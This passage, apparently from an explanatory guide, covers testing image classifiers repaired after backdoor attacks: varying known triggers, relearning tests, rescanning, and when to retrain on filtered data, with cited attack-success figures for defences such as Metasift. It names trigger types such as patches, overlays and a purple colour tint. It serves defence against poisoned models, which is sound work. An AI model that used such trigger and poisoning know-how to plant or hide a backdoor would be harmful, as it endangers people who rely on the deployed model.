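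The alternative triggers are also less convenient than the original because the team computed a separate one for each image. They left the search for a single, reusable trigger to future work.

None of the four backdoors used a colour filter, but the argument about the last layer doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, so it could apply to filters. The purple tint that set off the sunset-style backdoor is a colour filter, but it did so in models that nobody had repaired.

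### How to test a repaired model

A low ASR on the known trigger shows that the trigger no longer works, but the backdoor may still be there. The relearning results are stronger evidence for this than the 2026 study because they include a clean model.

A tester should start with the known trigger but vary it, for example by raising an overlay's blend ratio or strengthening a filter. The tester should then scan the repaired model again, using a search that covers whole-image changes, and check any alarm against clean models as described earlier.

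A tester who has the trigger can also repeat the relearning test on a copy of the model. The test must use very few triggered images. Min and colleagues warn that using ten patch images instead of five would have significantly raised the ASR of a clean CIFAR-10 model.

One successful repair is not enough to judge a method. When Abad and colleagues repeated the same patch experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. Defenders should therefore test the exact model they will deploy, not another copy repaired in the same way.

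### When to retrain instead

Retraining from filtered data is the safer choice when the defender has the training data, the resources to train a new model, and a filter that works on the suspected kind of trigger. The new model must start from random or trusted weights, because training the backdoored model further would be fine-tuning, which has the weaknesses described above.

The CLIP experiments described earlier support this for overlays, since retraining on filtered data almost eliminated that backdoor. In Abad and colleagues' ImageNet tests, Metasift, which acts on the data before training, was the only defence that worked well. It kept the ASR of patches, overlays and warping at or below 0.7%, with clean accuracy of about 71%.

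Filtering can fail badly too. On CIFAR-100, Metasift left clean accuracy at about 13% even when the data contained no poison, and the average ASR reached 68% at the highest poisoning rate. The filtered images need checking before an expensive training run, and a model trained on them needs the same tests as a repaired one.

A defender with only a few clean images usually has to repair the model or reject it. Li and colleagues reached only 61% accuracy when they trained their small network from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10, while repairing a backdoored model with the same amount of data gave about 81%. That 20-point gain may justify repairing the model for a photo-sorting app. For a door lock or a vehicle, where one surviving trigger could do serious harm, it is safer to reject the model and find one with a known history.
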